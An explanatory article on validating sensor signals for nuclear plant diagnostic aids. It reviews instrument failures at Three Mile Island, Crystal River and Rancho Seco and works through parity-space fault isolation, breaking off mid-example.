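# Sensor signal validation for nuclear diagnostic aids

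## What is signal validation, and what was it for?

Signal validation is the automatic checking of plant measurements before a person or a program relies on them. In a nuclear power station, these measurements include temperatures, pressures, flows and water levels, which appear in the control room as numbers, needles and lights. *An Integrated Signal Validation System for Nuclear Power Plants* (Holbert and Upadhyaya, 1990) defines validation as the detection, isolation and characterization of faulty signals. Detection means establishing that some measurement is wrong, isolation (or fault isolation) means finding out which one, and characterization means identifying the kind of fault. Many validation programs also performed estimation, which meant calculating a best value for the quantity from the measurements that had passed the check.

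Signal validation became a research programme after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, when operators misjudged the state of a reactor while its core overheated. Inquiries criticised the way control rooms presented information, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later required every plant to have a computer display of safety-critical variables. Control-room computers depended on readings from instruments that could be wrong. In *Signal validation for nuclear power plants*, Deckert, Fisher and colleagues (1983) said their purpose was to make the information displayed to the operator more reliable. Holbert and Upadhyaya also had a commercial motive, as they expected properly validated signals to raise plant availability, the share of time in which a station can generate electricity.

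### The plant

Three Mile Island was a pressurized water reactor, a type in which the nuclear fuel, or core, heats water kept under enough pressure not to boil. Pumps drive this water, the primary coolant, around a closed circuit. According to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual*, the hot coolant flows through tubes in a steam generator and boils a separate supply of water (the feedwater) around them, and the resulting steam turns the turbine. The pressurizer, a tank of water with steam above it, is connected to the circuit by a pipe and controls the pressure. Electric heaters in the tank boil more water to raise the pressure, and a spray of cooler water condenses steam to lower it. If the pressure keeps rising, a relief valve opens and releases steam into another tank. When the coolant warms, it expands into the pressurizer and raises both the water level and the pressure; when it cools,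 both fall. Operators also use the pressurizer's water level to judge how much water the whole circuit holds, which works only while the rest of the circuit is full.

In a boiling water reactor, the water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine, so there is no separate steam circuit.

### From the tank to the screen

People in the control room observe the water in the pressurizer only through a long chain of equipment, and each part can fail in its own way.

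A typical level instrument infers the water level in a tank by comparing the weight of the water with the weight of a reference column of water in a pipe beside it. If the reference column heats up and some of it boils away, the instrument shows a level that is too high, even if all the electronics work. A transmitter converts the pressure difference between the two into an electric current, commonly from 4 milliamperes for an empty tank to 20 for a full one. If a technician has calibrated the transmitter wrongly, it is off by the same amount every day (a bias). Its calibration may also change gradually over months (drift). Interference on the cable adds noise.

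The transmitter also needs a power supply. If the supply fails, the current drops to zero, and a computer can recognise the reading as impossible because no real water level produces less than 4 milliamperes. Other circuits represent the measurement as a voltage that runs from negative to positive, with zero in the middle of the scale. On such a circuit, a dead channel gives the same reading as a half-full tank.

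The signal then passes through electronics that prepare it for a computer. In *Analytic Redundancy for On-Line Fault Diagnosis in a Nuclear Reactor*, Ray, Geiger and colleagues (1983) describe the equipment they used for experiments on a 5-megawatt research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: amplifiers for the weak signals, filters, signal conditioners, analog-to-digital converters and, at the end, a minicomputer. Isolators on the crucial sensors prevented faults in the diagnostic equipment from affecting the reactor's operation. If a converter stops updating, the screen keeps showing its last value, which looks plausible but no longer reflects the plant's condition.

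Finally, the computer converts the signal into engineering units, such as percent or degrees, and attaches a name. A wrong scale factor in its files has the same effect as a badly calibrated transmitter. If the name is wrong, the number may be accurate but belong to another tank. A lamp can mislead in the same way if a designer labels it as showing a valve's position but wires it to the command sent to the valve.

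Digital conversion can also make a poor measurement look like a good one. In its 1981 guidance NUREG-0696, the NRC specified 12-bit resolution for a planned data link between the plants and its own operations center. That divides the scale into 4,096 steps, so a screen could display a level in steps of about a fortieth of a percent of the scale even if the transmitter was off by ten percent.

Sensors outside the nuclear industry still develop the same faults. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026), which sets out a vocabulary of faults for ventilation systems, defines bias, drift and freezing much as a nuclear engineer would have in 1983. *Tureis* (2026), a work on smart-home sensors, distinguishes faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it sending wrong data. A sensor that stops sending data is easy to notice, but one that sticks may do so at a value inside its normal range. A single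 reading will then look normal, and an engineer can find the fault only by comparing that reading with something else.

### Why two sensors are not enough

The obvious comparison is with another sensor on the same tank. Engineers call this direct redundancy: two or more sensors measuring the same quantity.

Suppose that two instruments give the pressurizer level as 50 percent and 62 percent, and that each has an error bound of 3 points, the largest error a healthy instrument can make. Two healthy instruments could differ by at most 6 points, with one reading 3 too high and the other 3 too low. These differ by 12, so at least one is faulty. Establishing that a fault exists is called detection. But the two readings alone don't show whether the level is near 50 or near 62. Averaging them doesn't help, because the average, 56, is 6 points from each reading and so outside both error bounds.

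Now add a third instrument, reading 51. It agrees with the first and not with the second, so the suspicion falls on 62, and the operator can have an estimate of about 50.5 from the remaining pair. This is why Ray and colleagues put the minimum for reliable isolation at three measurements. With two, they write, an engineer can detect a failure but usually cannot identify the failed sensor. ("Usually", because one of the two may give itself away in some other manner, for instance by reading below zero.)

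The inference assumes that faults occur one at a time and independently. If two of the three instruments are wrong by the same amount, they agree with each other and the healthy one appears faulty. Such a common-mode failure, in which several sensors fail together in the same way, can happen if one technician calibrated all three against the same faulty gauge, or if the heat of an accident boils off all three reference columns at once. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same make in the same place does little to solve this problem.

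A better comparison uses analytic redundancy, an extra value for a quantity calculated from other measurements through a physical relationship. When a steam generator is running steadily and its water level is constant, the feedwater going in must equal the steam coming out, apart from small losses, so a measurement of steam flow also gives a value for feedwater flow. The calculated value can take the place of the missing third sensor. This had some practical importance because, according to Ray and colleagues, commercial plants often had fewer than three sensors on variables outside the safety systems, such as feedwater flow and main steam flow, and cost, lack of space or radiation often ruled out installing more.

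The calculated value also has its own causes of error, so it provides a check on common-mode failure. If two flow meters agree with each other but disagree with the calculation, the meters may have failed together. They may also be right, and Ray and colleagues list the other explanations: a plant component has malfunctioned (a leaking pipe, for example, makes outflow differ from inflow), or an input to the calculation is wrong. Choosing among these takes further information. Analytic redundancy lets a program detect more kinds of faults, but it also means that a disagreement can result from the condition of the plant as well as from a faulty instrument.

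### The aids that needed the data

The safety parameter display system (SPDS), which the NRC required after Three Mile Island, gathers a minimum set of variables in one place. From these the crew can judge whether the core is being cooled and the coolant system and containment building are intact, without surveying the whole control room. Under the NRC's 1981 guidance, all data for the display "shall be validated where practicable on a realtime basis", for example by comparing redundant sensors or checking a value against preset limits, and the display had to identify any variable that failed the check. The words "where practicable" gave designers considerable discretion. The same chapter was stricter about availability, setting a goal that the display be out of service no more than one percent of the time.

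Manufacturers soon offered much more than the NRC had asked for. In *A Method for Analytical Evaluation of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, Rouse, Kisner and colleagues (1984) reviewed twelve aids, chosen because each did more than rearrange existing data, and complained of "rather sweeping claims by decision-aid designers".

Some of these were disturbance analysis systems. Sillamaa and Acchione, in *Disturbance Analysis in Nuclear Power Plants*, apply the term to any systematic procedure that helps an operator answer the question "What has failed?" The idea was older than the accident. Meijer, Frogner and Long trace it to a computer that analysed alarms at Oldbury, an English station commissioned in 1968. Their paper appears in *Procedures and Systems for Assisting an Operator* (1980), the German reactor-safety company GRS's proceedings of a meeting it hosted in Munich. Their own prototype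 checked the sensor readings for consistency and validity, then matched incoming alarms against diagrams of causes and consequences. It gave the operator the likely cause, what might follow and what to do. They had demonstrated it only on a training simulator, whose signals carried no noise, according to the record of the discussion in Munich.

Rule-based expert systems arrived a little later. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge, typically as if-then rules, and a program applies the rules to each case. *REACTOR* (Nelson, 1982) described one that would help operators diagnose and treat reactor accidents. Nelson compared the crew to a doctor, who has little to do while the patient is well but must act quickly and correctly when the patient is ill, and he warned that a wrong diagnosis could have severe consequences.

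### The case for validating first

All these aids, and any diagnostic aid since, face the same objection. If the program treats its data as true, a bad reading leads to a wrong diagnosis, given with as much confidence as a correct one.

A diagnostic aid might use this hypothetical rule: "If the steam pressure in steam generator A falls rapidly while that in B holds steady, conclude that steam line A has ruptured, with 90 percent confidence, and advise the operator to isolate A." The rule is sound. But if the thin pipe connecting a pressure transmitter to steam line A springs a leak, the reading could fall from 60 bar to 35 in a minute while the true pressure stays at 60. A check against preset limits would accept the reading, because 35 bar is a possible pressure. The program would then find the rule's conditions met and report a ruptured steam line with 90 percent confidence. An operator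 who followed the advice would shut off a healthy steam generator and lose part of the plant's cooling.

The 90 percent is the expert's estimate of how often a real fall in pressure means a rupture. It doesn't account for the chance that the fall is not real, which can easily outweigh everything else because instrument faults are more common than serious accidents. If real falls of this kind happen once in a hundred years of operation and transmitter faults imitate them once in ten, only one of eleven such readings in a century is genuine. Confidence in the diagnosis should then be 0.9 divided by 11, or about 8 percent, but the screen still shows 90 percent. Two more transmitters on the same line, both reading 60 bar, would have exposed the false reading before the rule used it.

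Deyst, Kanazawa and Pasquenza (1981), in *Sensor Validation*, concluded that validation was a prerequisite for the successful use of disturbance analysis, whose benefits would "quickly be negated" if it could produce questionable or erroneous information. They also envisioned a single validated database from which every program in the control room would draw. Later designers built on that idea. Hajek, Miller and colleagues (1988), in *A Generic Task Approach*, planned an expert system that would take its readings from a plant computer after routine validation. They argued that this validation gave the operator enough confidence to start acting before the expert system had made its own sensor checks. Sharing validated data avoids repeating the same checks in each program, but a false reading that passes the common check reaches every aid at once, and their agreement then seems to confirm it.

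Operators have too many signals and too little time to validate them all themselves. *Development and testing of an integrated signal validation system*, a report by the University of Tennessee and the manufacturer Combustion Engineering, counts several hundred instrument channels in a large plant and concludes that an operator cannot validate so much information from so many sources. The NRC's guidance did expect crews to follow up the SPDS by looking at many other indicators, and an experienced operator does learn which gauges to distrust, but the aids existed because crews in an emergency already had too much to look at.

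A harder problem is validating the signals before diagnosis begins. Another report from the Tennessee project, also titled *Development and testing of an integrated signal validation system*, describes the most difficult task in signal validation as distinguishing changes caused by the process from those caused by a measurement fault. A pressure reading that drops from 60 bar to 35 could mean a leaking instrument pipe or a broken steam line. Comparing three transmitters may settle which it is, but with only one, the validator needs some notion of what the plant is doing, which is what the diagnostic aid was supposed to determine. Engineers at Ohio State University, concerned about how expert systems would perform on invalid data, tried a different order. Their paper *An expert system for sensor data validation and malfunction detection* (1987) describes a program meant to tolerate some bad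 data while the diagnosis was already under way.

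## What went wrong with plant indications in real events?

The leaking instrument pipe that imitates a broken steam line is an invented case. Real cases are on record from three American plants with reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox: Three Mile Island 2, Crystal River 3 in Florida and Rancho Seco in California. Events in the records are timed to the minute, and often to the second. Temperatures are in degrees Fahrenheit (700°F is about 370°C) and pressures are in pounds per square inch, or psi (1,000 psi is about 69 bar).

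### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

At 4:00 a.m., with the reactor at 97 to 98 percent power, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, and the turbine shut down about a second later. The coolant could no longer shed its heat, so its pressure rose. Within three seconds the relief valve on the pressurizer opened, and five seconds after that the reactor shut down automatically. By 13 seconds the pressure had dropped enough that the valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

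Rogovin and Frampton, in *Three Mile Island*, the report of the NRC's Special Inquiry Group, explain that the control room light for this valve showed whether the solenoid that opens the valve had power. The lamp, wiring and solenoid all worked, but the designers had used the command signal to indicate the valve's position. When the automatic controls cut the power, the light indicated a closed valve even if the valve was still open.

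Other instruments contradicted the light. After 25 minutes the pipe downstream of the valve was at 285°F, and after an hour and 20 minutes it was still at 283°F, while the pipes behind the two neighbouring safety valves were at 211°F and 219°F. The operators attributed the heat to a leak that one of these valves had had for some time before the accident, and to the relief valve opening once that morning. But a pipe warmed by one burst of steam should have cooled in the 55 minutes between readings. Gauges for the tank that collects the valve's discharge also showed the leak, but they were on a panel behind the main ones. The alarm printer typed one line every four seconds while several alarms arrived each second, and at one point it was an hour and 34 minutes behind. Two hours and 18 minutes into the accident, a shift supervisor who had just arrived closed a second valve in the same pipe.

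Meanwhile the pressurizer's water level misled the crew about how much coolant they had. The level dropped to 158 inches in the first 48 seconds and then climbed. *Investigation into Information Flow During the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Harpster, Moseley and colleagues, 1981) puts it above the top of the 400-inch scale within five and a half minutes. The gauge was right, but coolant was boiling elsewhere in the circuit, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, where the open valve kept the pressure low. The operators were trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. So they throttled the emergency pumps that were forcing water into the reactor and drained coolant faster, while more of it escaped through the valve.

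No instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel. Rogovin and Frampton call the pressurizer level an "inappropriate substitute" for that measurement. The crew could have worked out from two other readings that some of the fuel was above the water. Two hours into the accident, the pressure was 735 psi, at which water boils at about 511°F, and the pipe carrying coolant out of the reactor (the hot leg) was at 558°F. The hot leg therefore held steam, and steam can be that much hotter than its boiling point only if it has passed over uncovered fuel. The control room had a printed table of boiling points, but nobody drew this conclusion.

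Soon afterwards the hot-leg gauge reached the top of its scale, 620°F, and the cold-leg gauge reached the bottom of its scale, 520°F. A third meter displayed the average of the two, so it stayed at 570°F. The operators evidently took the steady reading to mean that nothing was changing. Gauges with a wider range were still working, but the operators habitually used the narrow-range ones, which they could read more precisely.

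The best evidence of the core's condition came from thermocouples, temperature sensors mounted just above the fuel. The equipment that processed their signals could not handle readings above 700°F, so the computer printed a row of question marks instead, as it also did for a broken sensor. Some time after 8:00, technicians measured the thermocouple voltages by hand in a room below the control room. According to Harpster and colleagues, the readings ran from 80°F to 2,620°F. The engineer in charge passed on only the first few, which ranged from about 200°F to 2,300°F. He and the station superintendent later testified that they had discounted the high values because they were sure the low ones were wrong. The technicians wrote the rest in a book, left it on a console and evacuated with the other nonessential staff. At 8:22 technicians measured the hot leg directly and got 729°F, which people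 also disbelieved at first. That afternoon a supervisor told the NRC that the question marks meant a malfunction of the sensor or the computer, and did not mention that excessive heat also produced them.

Their distrust was partly justified. In *TMI Accident*, a memorandum to an NRC commissioner, Snyder (1979) examined thermocouple readings said to be near 4,000°F. A technician had measured about 75 millivolts and extrapolated the temperature, because the standard tables end at 55 millivolts, or 2,500°F. But the metals in these thermocouples melt at about 2,700°F, so no true reading could be higher. Snyder's first explanation was that the wires had melted and fused at several points, each of which added its own voltage. If so, the calculated temperature was wrong, but the readings were still evidence of real damage, since only extreme heat could have fused the wires.

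Rogovin and Frampton found that very few instruments failed during the Three Mile Island accident, although it became the standard argument for checking sensors. The pressurizer level gauges, for instance, did not begin to fail until the following evening. A program that checked only for broken sensors would have accepted the readings that misled the crew most.

### Crystal River 3, 26 February 1980

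At Crystal River, many instruments failed at once when a short circuit removed a 24-volt supply. The sequence of events attached to the NRC's *Partial Loss of Non-Nuclear Instrument System Power Supply During Operation* (1980) starts with this short circuit at 14:23:21, with the reactor at full power. The supply fed the "non-nuclear instrumentation", the ordinary channels for temperature, pressure, flow and level, and about 70 percent of this instrumentation became inoperable or inaccurate. The relief valve opened in the same second because losing the voltage switched the circuit that controlled it.

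The dead channels kept giving readings instead of dropping to zero. Indicated cold-leg temperature, normally 557°F, and indicated hot-leg temperature both went to 570°F. Indicated steam pressure at the turbine went to 900 psi. The plant's automatic control system used these false readings. It withdrew control rods because the indicated coolant temperature was too low, and it cut the feedwater to almost nothing because the readings implied that the reactor was producing little heat. Power rose to 103 percent while the steam generators were losing their water. After 14 seconds the reactor shut down on high pressure. In the NRC's *Briefing on Crystal River* (1980), an inspector described a further effect: a false level reading of 50 percent in one steam generator kept its feedwater valve shut until the generator boiled dry.

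What the crew did next bears comparison with the year before. Hanrahan (1980), in *OPE Evaluation of the Impact of Post TMI-2 NRC Requirements*, set the two events side by side for the commissioners. The main entries are these:

| Event or action | Crystal River 3 | Three Mile Island 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor shuts down automatically | 14 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Operator isolates the open relief valve | 2 min 29 s | about 2½ hours |
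| Emergency injection starts | 3 min 20 s | 2 min |
| Operator reduces injection | not until instruments were back | 4½ min |
| Operator restores emergency feedwater | 9 min | 8 min |
| Crew confirms natural circulation of coolant | 20 min | 1 month |

Three Mile Island and Crystal River behaved much alike for the first few minutes, though the automatic systems at Three Mile Island were, if anything, quicker. The crews differed in how they treated the relief valve and the injection pumps. At Crystal River, the operator closed the block valve in response to an alarm on the discharge tank. He then left the pumps at full flow because he had no pressurizer level reading on his panel, and the procedures written after Three Mile Island required him to keep injecting until he could show that the coolant was well below boiling. The NRC judged that he was right to conclude he had too little information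 to justify stopping the pumps.

As a result, the pressurizer filled completely, a safety valve opened, and about 43,000 gallons of coolant spilled onto the floor of the reactor building. Operators at Three Mile Island had throttled the pumps to avoid this outcome. In this event, the core stayed covered, and survey teams found no radiation above background outside the plant.

The crew also had better evidence about boiling. Four working "saturation meters" displayed the margin between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point, which nobody had calculated during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The margin shrank to 8°F at about 14:30. Three minutes later, the core thermocouples showed at most 560°F at a pressure of 2,353 psi, a margin of 100°F. The NRC had required such meters after Three Mile Island, and a badly seated circuit card for one such meter had caused the short circuit.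 A technician had installed the card without being able to see the pins, and it held for about two weeks.

Hanrahan credits the retraining and the new procedures. The record supports this, although he worked for the agency that had ordered them and conceded that operator performance is hard to measure. It also helped that the crew's first alarm indicated the loss of the instrument supply, so they knew from the start that their panel was unreliable, whereas nothing at Three Mile Island cast doubt on the valve light. The crew also kept more useful instruments than the 70 percent figure suggests. At the NRC briefing, regional director James O'Reilly estimated that they had lost 70 to 80 percent of everything in the control room but about half of what an operator would have needed.

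Some of those losses were unnecessary. The plant had spare channels for several variables, powered from a second supply. But the main and the spare signal reached the panel through one shared amplifier, which ran on the failed supply, so switching to the spare would not have restored the panel reading. The plant computer took its signal from a point before the amplifier and still had a good pressurizer level, which the crew apparently never called up.

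Within ten days of the reactor trip at Crystal River 3, the NRC sent every operator of a Babcock & Wilcox plant a letter, *Crystal River 3 Reactor Trip from Approximately 100% Full Power* (1980), asking "how the operator determines which information is reliable" after a failure like the one there.

### Rancho Seco, 19 March 1984

The NRC's *Plant Transients Induced by Failure of Non-Nuclear Instrumentation Power* (1984) describes a hydrogen explosion and fire at Rancho Seco's generator, which damaged equipment and weakened an electrical supply. While staff were restoring the supply, one of the two instrument power systems lost its 24-volt output for about four minutes. Many instruments moved to mid-scale, and the "Power On" lights appeared to be out. The operators concluded that they had lost all the non-nuclear instruments, but they had lost only some. They followed the procedure for a complete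 loss, which required them to start the emergency injection by hand. Pressure rose, and a safety valve opened twice, about 140 psi below its proper setting, and closed again.

Midscale is where a dead channel comes to rest on a circuit that runs from negative to positive voltage. Suppose that −10 volts stands for 520°F and +10 volts for 620°F. Each volt is then worth 5°F, and a channel with no voltage at all reads

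520 + 5 × (0 + 10) = 570°F.

A mid-scale reading of 570°F passes a range check with limits of 520 and 620°F because it is as far as possible from both limits. The false values at Crystal River fit this pattern. Three Mile Island, a plant of the same make, used scales of 520 to 620°F for coolant temperature and 600 to 1,200 psi for steam pressure, whose midpoints are 570°F and 900 psi. Tighter limits would help little, because the false cold-leg temperature was only 13°F from normal, and a limit narrow enough to catch it would also trigger alarms during ordinary changes of power.

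Other checks would have caught the false readings. The value jumped when the power failed, and many channels jumped at the same instant. The readings were also physically inconsistent. A reactor at full power heats the water passing through it, so the hot and cold legs cannot both be at 570°F.

People can also make such comparisons if they still have trustworthy readings to compare against. Five weeks after the Rancho Seco event, Crystal River lost its other instrument supply. According to the NRC, the operators immediately identified the false readings by checking a duplicate set on the healthy supply. They could not prevent the shutdown because the control system had already acted on the false signals and cut the feedwater to one steam generator. Rancho Seco's owner considered adding a single computer command to display every reading unaffected by a power failure. The existing procedure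 took several minutes, about as long as the outage had lasted.

### Kinds of input corruption

Input corruption is any condition in which the data reaching an aid misrepresent the plant. These events include at least six kinds of input corruption, and direct redundancy would have reliably handled few of them.

| Kind | Example | Would comparing like sensors have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled signal | Valve light showing the command | No, if the second light used the same circuit |
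| Misused proxy | Pressurizer level taken for total coolant | No, because every level sensor could be right |
| Reading beyond the scale | Average temperature fixed at 570°F | Only with a wider-range sensor |
| Dead channel at a plausible value | Midscale failures | Only with a separately powered channel |
| Late data | Alarm printer 94 minutes behind | No |
| Damaged sensor | Thermocouple at "4,000°F" | Perhaps, if its neighbours had survived |

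The mislabelled light could usefully have been compared with a measurement downstream of the valve, such as the pipe temperature or the discharge tank pressure. This is a rough form of analytic redundancy, and it would have needed some allowance for the old leak. To catch late data, the program only needs to check a time stamp on the data. In the case of the fixed average, a program that tested each input against the ends of its scale before averaging would have rejected both inputs, whereas one that tested only the average would have found a normal temperature.

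The misused proxy fits this list less neatly because arguably no signal was corrupt. The gauge correctly showed a high level in the pressurizer, but people took it as a measure of the water in the whole system. A diagnostic program can contain the same error as a rule ("if pressurizer level is high, coolant is sufficient"), and no check on the gauge will remove it. The program must also test the condition under which the rule holds, in this case that the rest of the circuit is not boiling. The neutron detectors outside the reactor posed the same problem. They registered more neutrons because the water around the core had turned to froth and blocked fewer of them, and the operators feared that the reactor was restarting.

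Power failures show that installing redundant sensors does not guarantee the operator independent readings. Two sensors in the tank are independent only up to the first component they share. At Crystal River, that component was an amplifier just before the display, so counting the sensors on a design drawing would have suggested redundancy that the operator did not have.

### The danger of rejecting true readings

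A validator can accept a false reading or reject a true one. Crystal River's control system accepted a false reading and let a steam generator boil dry. At Rancho Seco the crew disregarded instruments that were still working, though the mistake at least pushed them towards more cooling. At Three Mile Island people dismissed readings that were true and alarming.

The clearest example came at 1:50 p.m., when the pressure in the reactor building rose sharply to 28 psi and fell back within minutes. Steam had reacted with the overheated metal around the fuel to form hydrogen, which then burned. According to Rogovin and Frampton, people first blamed the spike on an instrument malfunction. Some supervisors soon reasoned that several independent instruments would not all fail the same way at once, but the control room staff did not generally understand what the spike meant until late the next night.

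Some invented numbers illustrate the supervisors' reasoning. Suppose that on a given day a real spike has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and each gauge has a 1 in 100 chance of showing a false one. If a single gauge jumps, a fault is 100 times as likely as a real spike, so scepticism is sensible. If three gauges jump together and their faults are independent, the chance of three false spikes is one in a million, so a real spike is 100 times as likely. This second conclusion may not hold if the gauges share a failing power supply, which could make all three jump together without a real spike.

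The core thermocouples were harder to judge because they disagreed with one another. Readings of 80°F and 2,620°F from the same core suggested broken equipment, and some of it probably was broken, but the engineers wrongly concluded that they could disregard all the readings. A better test was to compare the high readings with other kinds of instruments, which supported them. The hot legs were above 700°F, and radiation monitors were going off scale. Much of the fuel damage had probably occurred by then, so believing the thermocouples would not have saved the core, but the crew and the outside officials deciding whether to evacuate would have known how serious the accident was.

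An automatic validator could easily repeat the mistake. Engineers set its limits from what they expect the plant to do, and a severe accident takes the plant outside those limits. A validator with a 700°F limit on the thermocouples would have discarded every reading that revealed the damage. One that took a vote among neighbouring sensors could have discarded the hottest readings, because the temperature in a damaged core really does vary from place to place. Loosening the limits lets more false readings through. The computer at Three Mile Island made matters worse by printing question marks instead of the value. If it had printed "above 700°F" for an over-range signal and question marks only for a broken sensor, the operators could have judged the reading themselves.

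## How does parity space expose a faulty sensor?

Comparing instruments would have exposed the false readings at Crystal River. To automate that comparison, engineers must decide how much disagreement to allow and how to tell which reading is wrong. After Three Mile Island, engineers working on this problem adopted methods already used in aircraft and spacecraft.

### From aircraft to reactors

An automatic flight control system must keep working if a sensor fails, but every spare sensor adds weight. Designers of navigation units therefore mount a few accelerometers at different angles, so that each measures a different mixture of the same three components of motion. Because their readings differ even when all are healthy, they can't be checked by simple subtraction. In 1977 Potter and Suman described how to combine the readings in fixed proportions, in what they called parity space, so that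 the true motion cancels and only the errors remain. Chow (1980), in *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extended the idea to readings taken at different moments.

The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked on aerospace and nuclear problems at the same time. *Failure Detection and Isolation Analysis of a Redundant Strapdown Inertial Measurement Unit* (Motyka, Landey and McKern, 1981) studied a navigation unit for NASA. Deckert, Desai and Deyst, who all later wrote on reactors, had helped devise sensor checks for an F-8 jet. *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (Chow, Lou and colleagues, 1984) rates the F-8 project as by far the most successful flight test of analytic redundancy up to then, though co-author Willsky had taken part in the project.

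In *Applications of Functional Redundancy to Instrument Failure Detection in Nuclear Reactors*, Albrecht (July 1979) advised the NRC to investigate analytic redundancy, which he called "functional redundancy". He argued that a computer comparing the pressurizer level reading with pressures, temperatures and flows could probably have warned the crew at Three Mile Island not to rely on it. As far as he knew, nobody had ever applied the technique to a nuclear power plant.

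Draper engineers Mukund Desai and Asok Ray published the general method in *Fault Detection and Isolation Methodology* (1981). With John Deyst, they then demonstrated it on a running research reactor in *Fault Detection and Isolation in a Nuclear Reactor* (1983).

### Removing the true value

Suppose that three instruments measure how much the coolant heats up as it passes through a reactor. Write their readings as a column m, the true value as x and their errors as a column e. Then

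m = Hx + e

where H, the measurement matrix, records how each instrument responds to the true value. If all three read in degrees, H is a column of ones, and the equation only states that each reading is the true value plus an error.

Nobody knows x. But an engineer can choose a second matrix, V, for which VH = 0. Multiplying the readings by it gives

p = Vm = VHx + Ve = Ve.

The true value cancels out, so the parity vector p depends only on the errors. If the reactor's power rises and the coolant heats up by 2 degrees, all three readings go up by 2 degrees and p does not change.

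Many matrices satisfy VH = 0. Ray and colleagues pick one whose rows have unit length and stand at right angles to each other. With this choice, equal and independent noise in the sensors spreads evenly over all directions of parity space. The length of p then has a plain meaning too: its square is the sum of the squared deviations of the readings from their average. Ray and Phoha (2002), in *Fault Detection and Identification via Multi-Level Hypotheses Testing*, print such a matrix for four sensors. The same pattern for three is:

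| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row of V | 0.816 | −0.408 | −0.408 |
| Second row of V | 0 | 0.707 | −0.707 |

The table has two rows because three readings of one unknown can disagree in only two independent ways. So p is a point on a plane, and each column of the table is an arrow on that plane. The three arrows are equally long and 120 degrees apart. If only sensor 1 has an error, f, then p equals f times the first column. A reading that is too high moves p along its sensor's arrow, and one that is too low moves p in the opposite direction.

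With two sensors, V has a single row, (0.707, −0.707), and both arrows lie on the same line. A high reading from the first sensor then produces the same p as a low reading from the second. An engineer therefore needs three measurements to isolate a fault.

### Three readings

Let the readings be 9.00, 7.73 and 7.74°C, each with an error bound of 0.4°C. The two components of p are

0.816 × 9.00 − 0.408 × (7.73 + 7.74) = 1.03

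0.707 × (7.73 − 7.74) = −0.007.

If all three sensors were healthy, p would lie near the origin. Here its length is 1.03, and it points within half a degree of the first arrow, so sensor 1 is reading high. Dividing 1.03 by the arrow's length, 0.816, gives the size of the error, about 1.27°C. Subtracting the average of the other two readings from sensor 1's reading of 9.00 gives the same figure.

The program needs the error bounds to decide whether 1.03 is too long. Ray and colleagues apply the bounds to each pair of readings. Two readings agree if they differ by no more than the sum of their bounds.

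| Pair | Difference (°C) | Sum of bounds (°C) | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.27 | 0.80 | No |
| 1 and 3 | 1.26 | 0.80 | No |
| 2 and 3 | 0.01 | 0.80 | Yes |

Sensor 1 disagrees with the other two, which agree with each other. The program isolates Sensor 1 and averages the remaining two to get 7.735°C.

The parity vector p does not appear in the table, but the table still tests it, because the difference between any two readings does not depend on x and can be calculated from p. On the plane, each pairwise rule defines a strip, and the three strips overlap in a hexagon around the origin. All three sensors agree as long as p stays inside the hexagon. Because the program only has to subtract and compare, testing by pairs saves computing time, which mattered on the minicomputers of 1983.

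### How far a sensor can drift unnoticed

Suppose now that sensor 1 starts out healthy at 7.74°C and drifts slowly upwards, while sensor 2 stays at 7.73°C and sensor 3 at 7.74°C. Sensor 1 conflicts with sensor 2 once it passes 8.53°C, and with both once it passes 8.54°C. Until then, the program accepts its reading, which can be as much as 0.8°C too high. That is twice the error bound and about a tenth of the measured value.

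The exact figure depends on how far off the two healthy sensors happen to be. If both read 0.4 too low, the program catches an upward drift in sensor 1 soon after it passes 0.4. If both read 0.4 too high, sensor 1 can drift upward by 1.2 before it conflicts with either.

An undetected drift affects the estimate less than the sensor's own reading, because the estimate is an average. An error of 0.8 in one of three readings moves the average by 0.27. Ray and colleagues mention the alternative of taking the middle reading, which would keep the estimate at 7.74 throughout. Averaging has the advantage of reducing random noise when all the sensors are healthy.

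### When the readings split

With more sensors, the program keeps the largest consistent subset, which is the biggest group in which every pair of readings agrees. Four readings give six pairs to check, and ten give 45. Each reading, with its bound, marks out an interval on the temperature scale. If every pair of intervals overlaps, all the intervals share at least one point, so a single true value could account for every reading in the group. In the example, the intervals for sensors 2 and 3 overlap from 7.34 to 8.13°C.

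Desai and Ray (1984), in *A Fault Detection and Isolation Methodology Theory and Application*, also identify the most inconsistent subset and look for the fault there. A sensor can therefore be more or less suspect, depending on how many others it contradicts.

Sometimes no single group is largest. Readings of 7.70, 7.74, 8.60 and 8.65 form two pairs, with no numerical reason to prefer either. With readings of 7.0, 7.7 and 8.4, the middle one agrees with both of the others, but they disagree with each other. The designer has to add a rule for such ties. Choosing the middle reading is reasonable in the second case, but the first case has no middle reading.

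If no pair agrees, as with 6.50, 7.74 and 9.00, at least two of the three sensors have failed. For these readings, the parity vector p points halfway between the directions for "sensor 1 low" and "sensor 3 high". This is consistent with sensor 2 being right, but p would be the same if the true value were 9.00 and sensors 1 and 2 both read low. Ray and colleagues conclude that the program can detect the fault but cannot isolate it, and may be unable to provide an estimate. Any diagnostic aid that uses the data must therefore be able to run without this value.

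Parity space does not protect against common-mode failures. The three arrows add up to zero, so p is the same whether sensors 1 and 2 both read too high by f or sensor 3 reads too low by f. If two of three cold-leg channels at Crystal River lost power and read 570°F while the third correctly read 557°F, a program with error bounds of 5°F would reject the working channel and report 570°F. If all three lost power and read 570°F, p would be zero and the program would detect no fault.

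### False alarms and missed faults

Wide error bounds hide faults and narrow ones cause false alarms. Ray and colleagues set theirs from manufacturers' tolerances and from data recorded on the reactor, and arrived at 0.3 to 0.5°C for temperature differences. The definition of an error bound assumes that a healthy sensor never exceeds it, but real noise has no firm maximum. The following figures assume random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2°C in each sensor and one sample per second:

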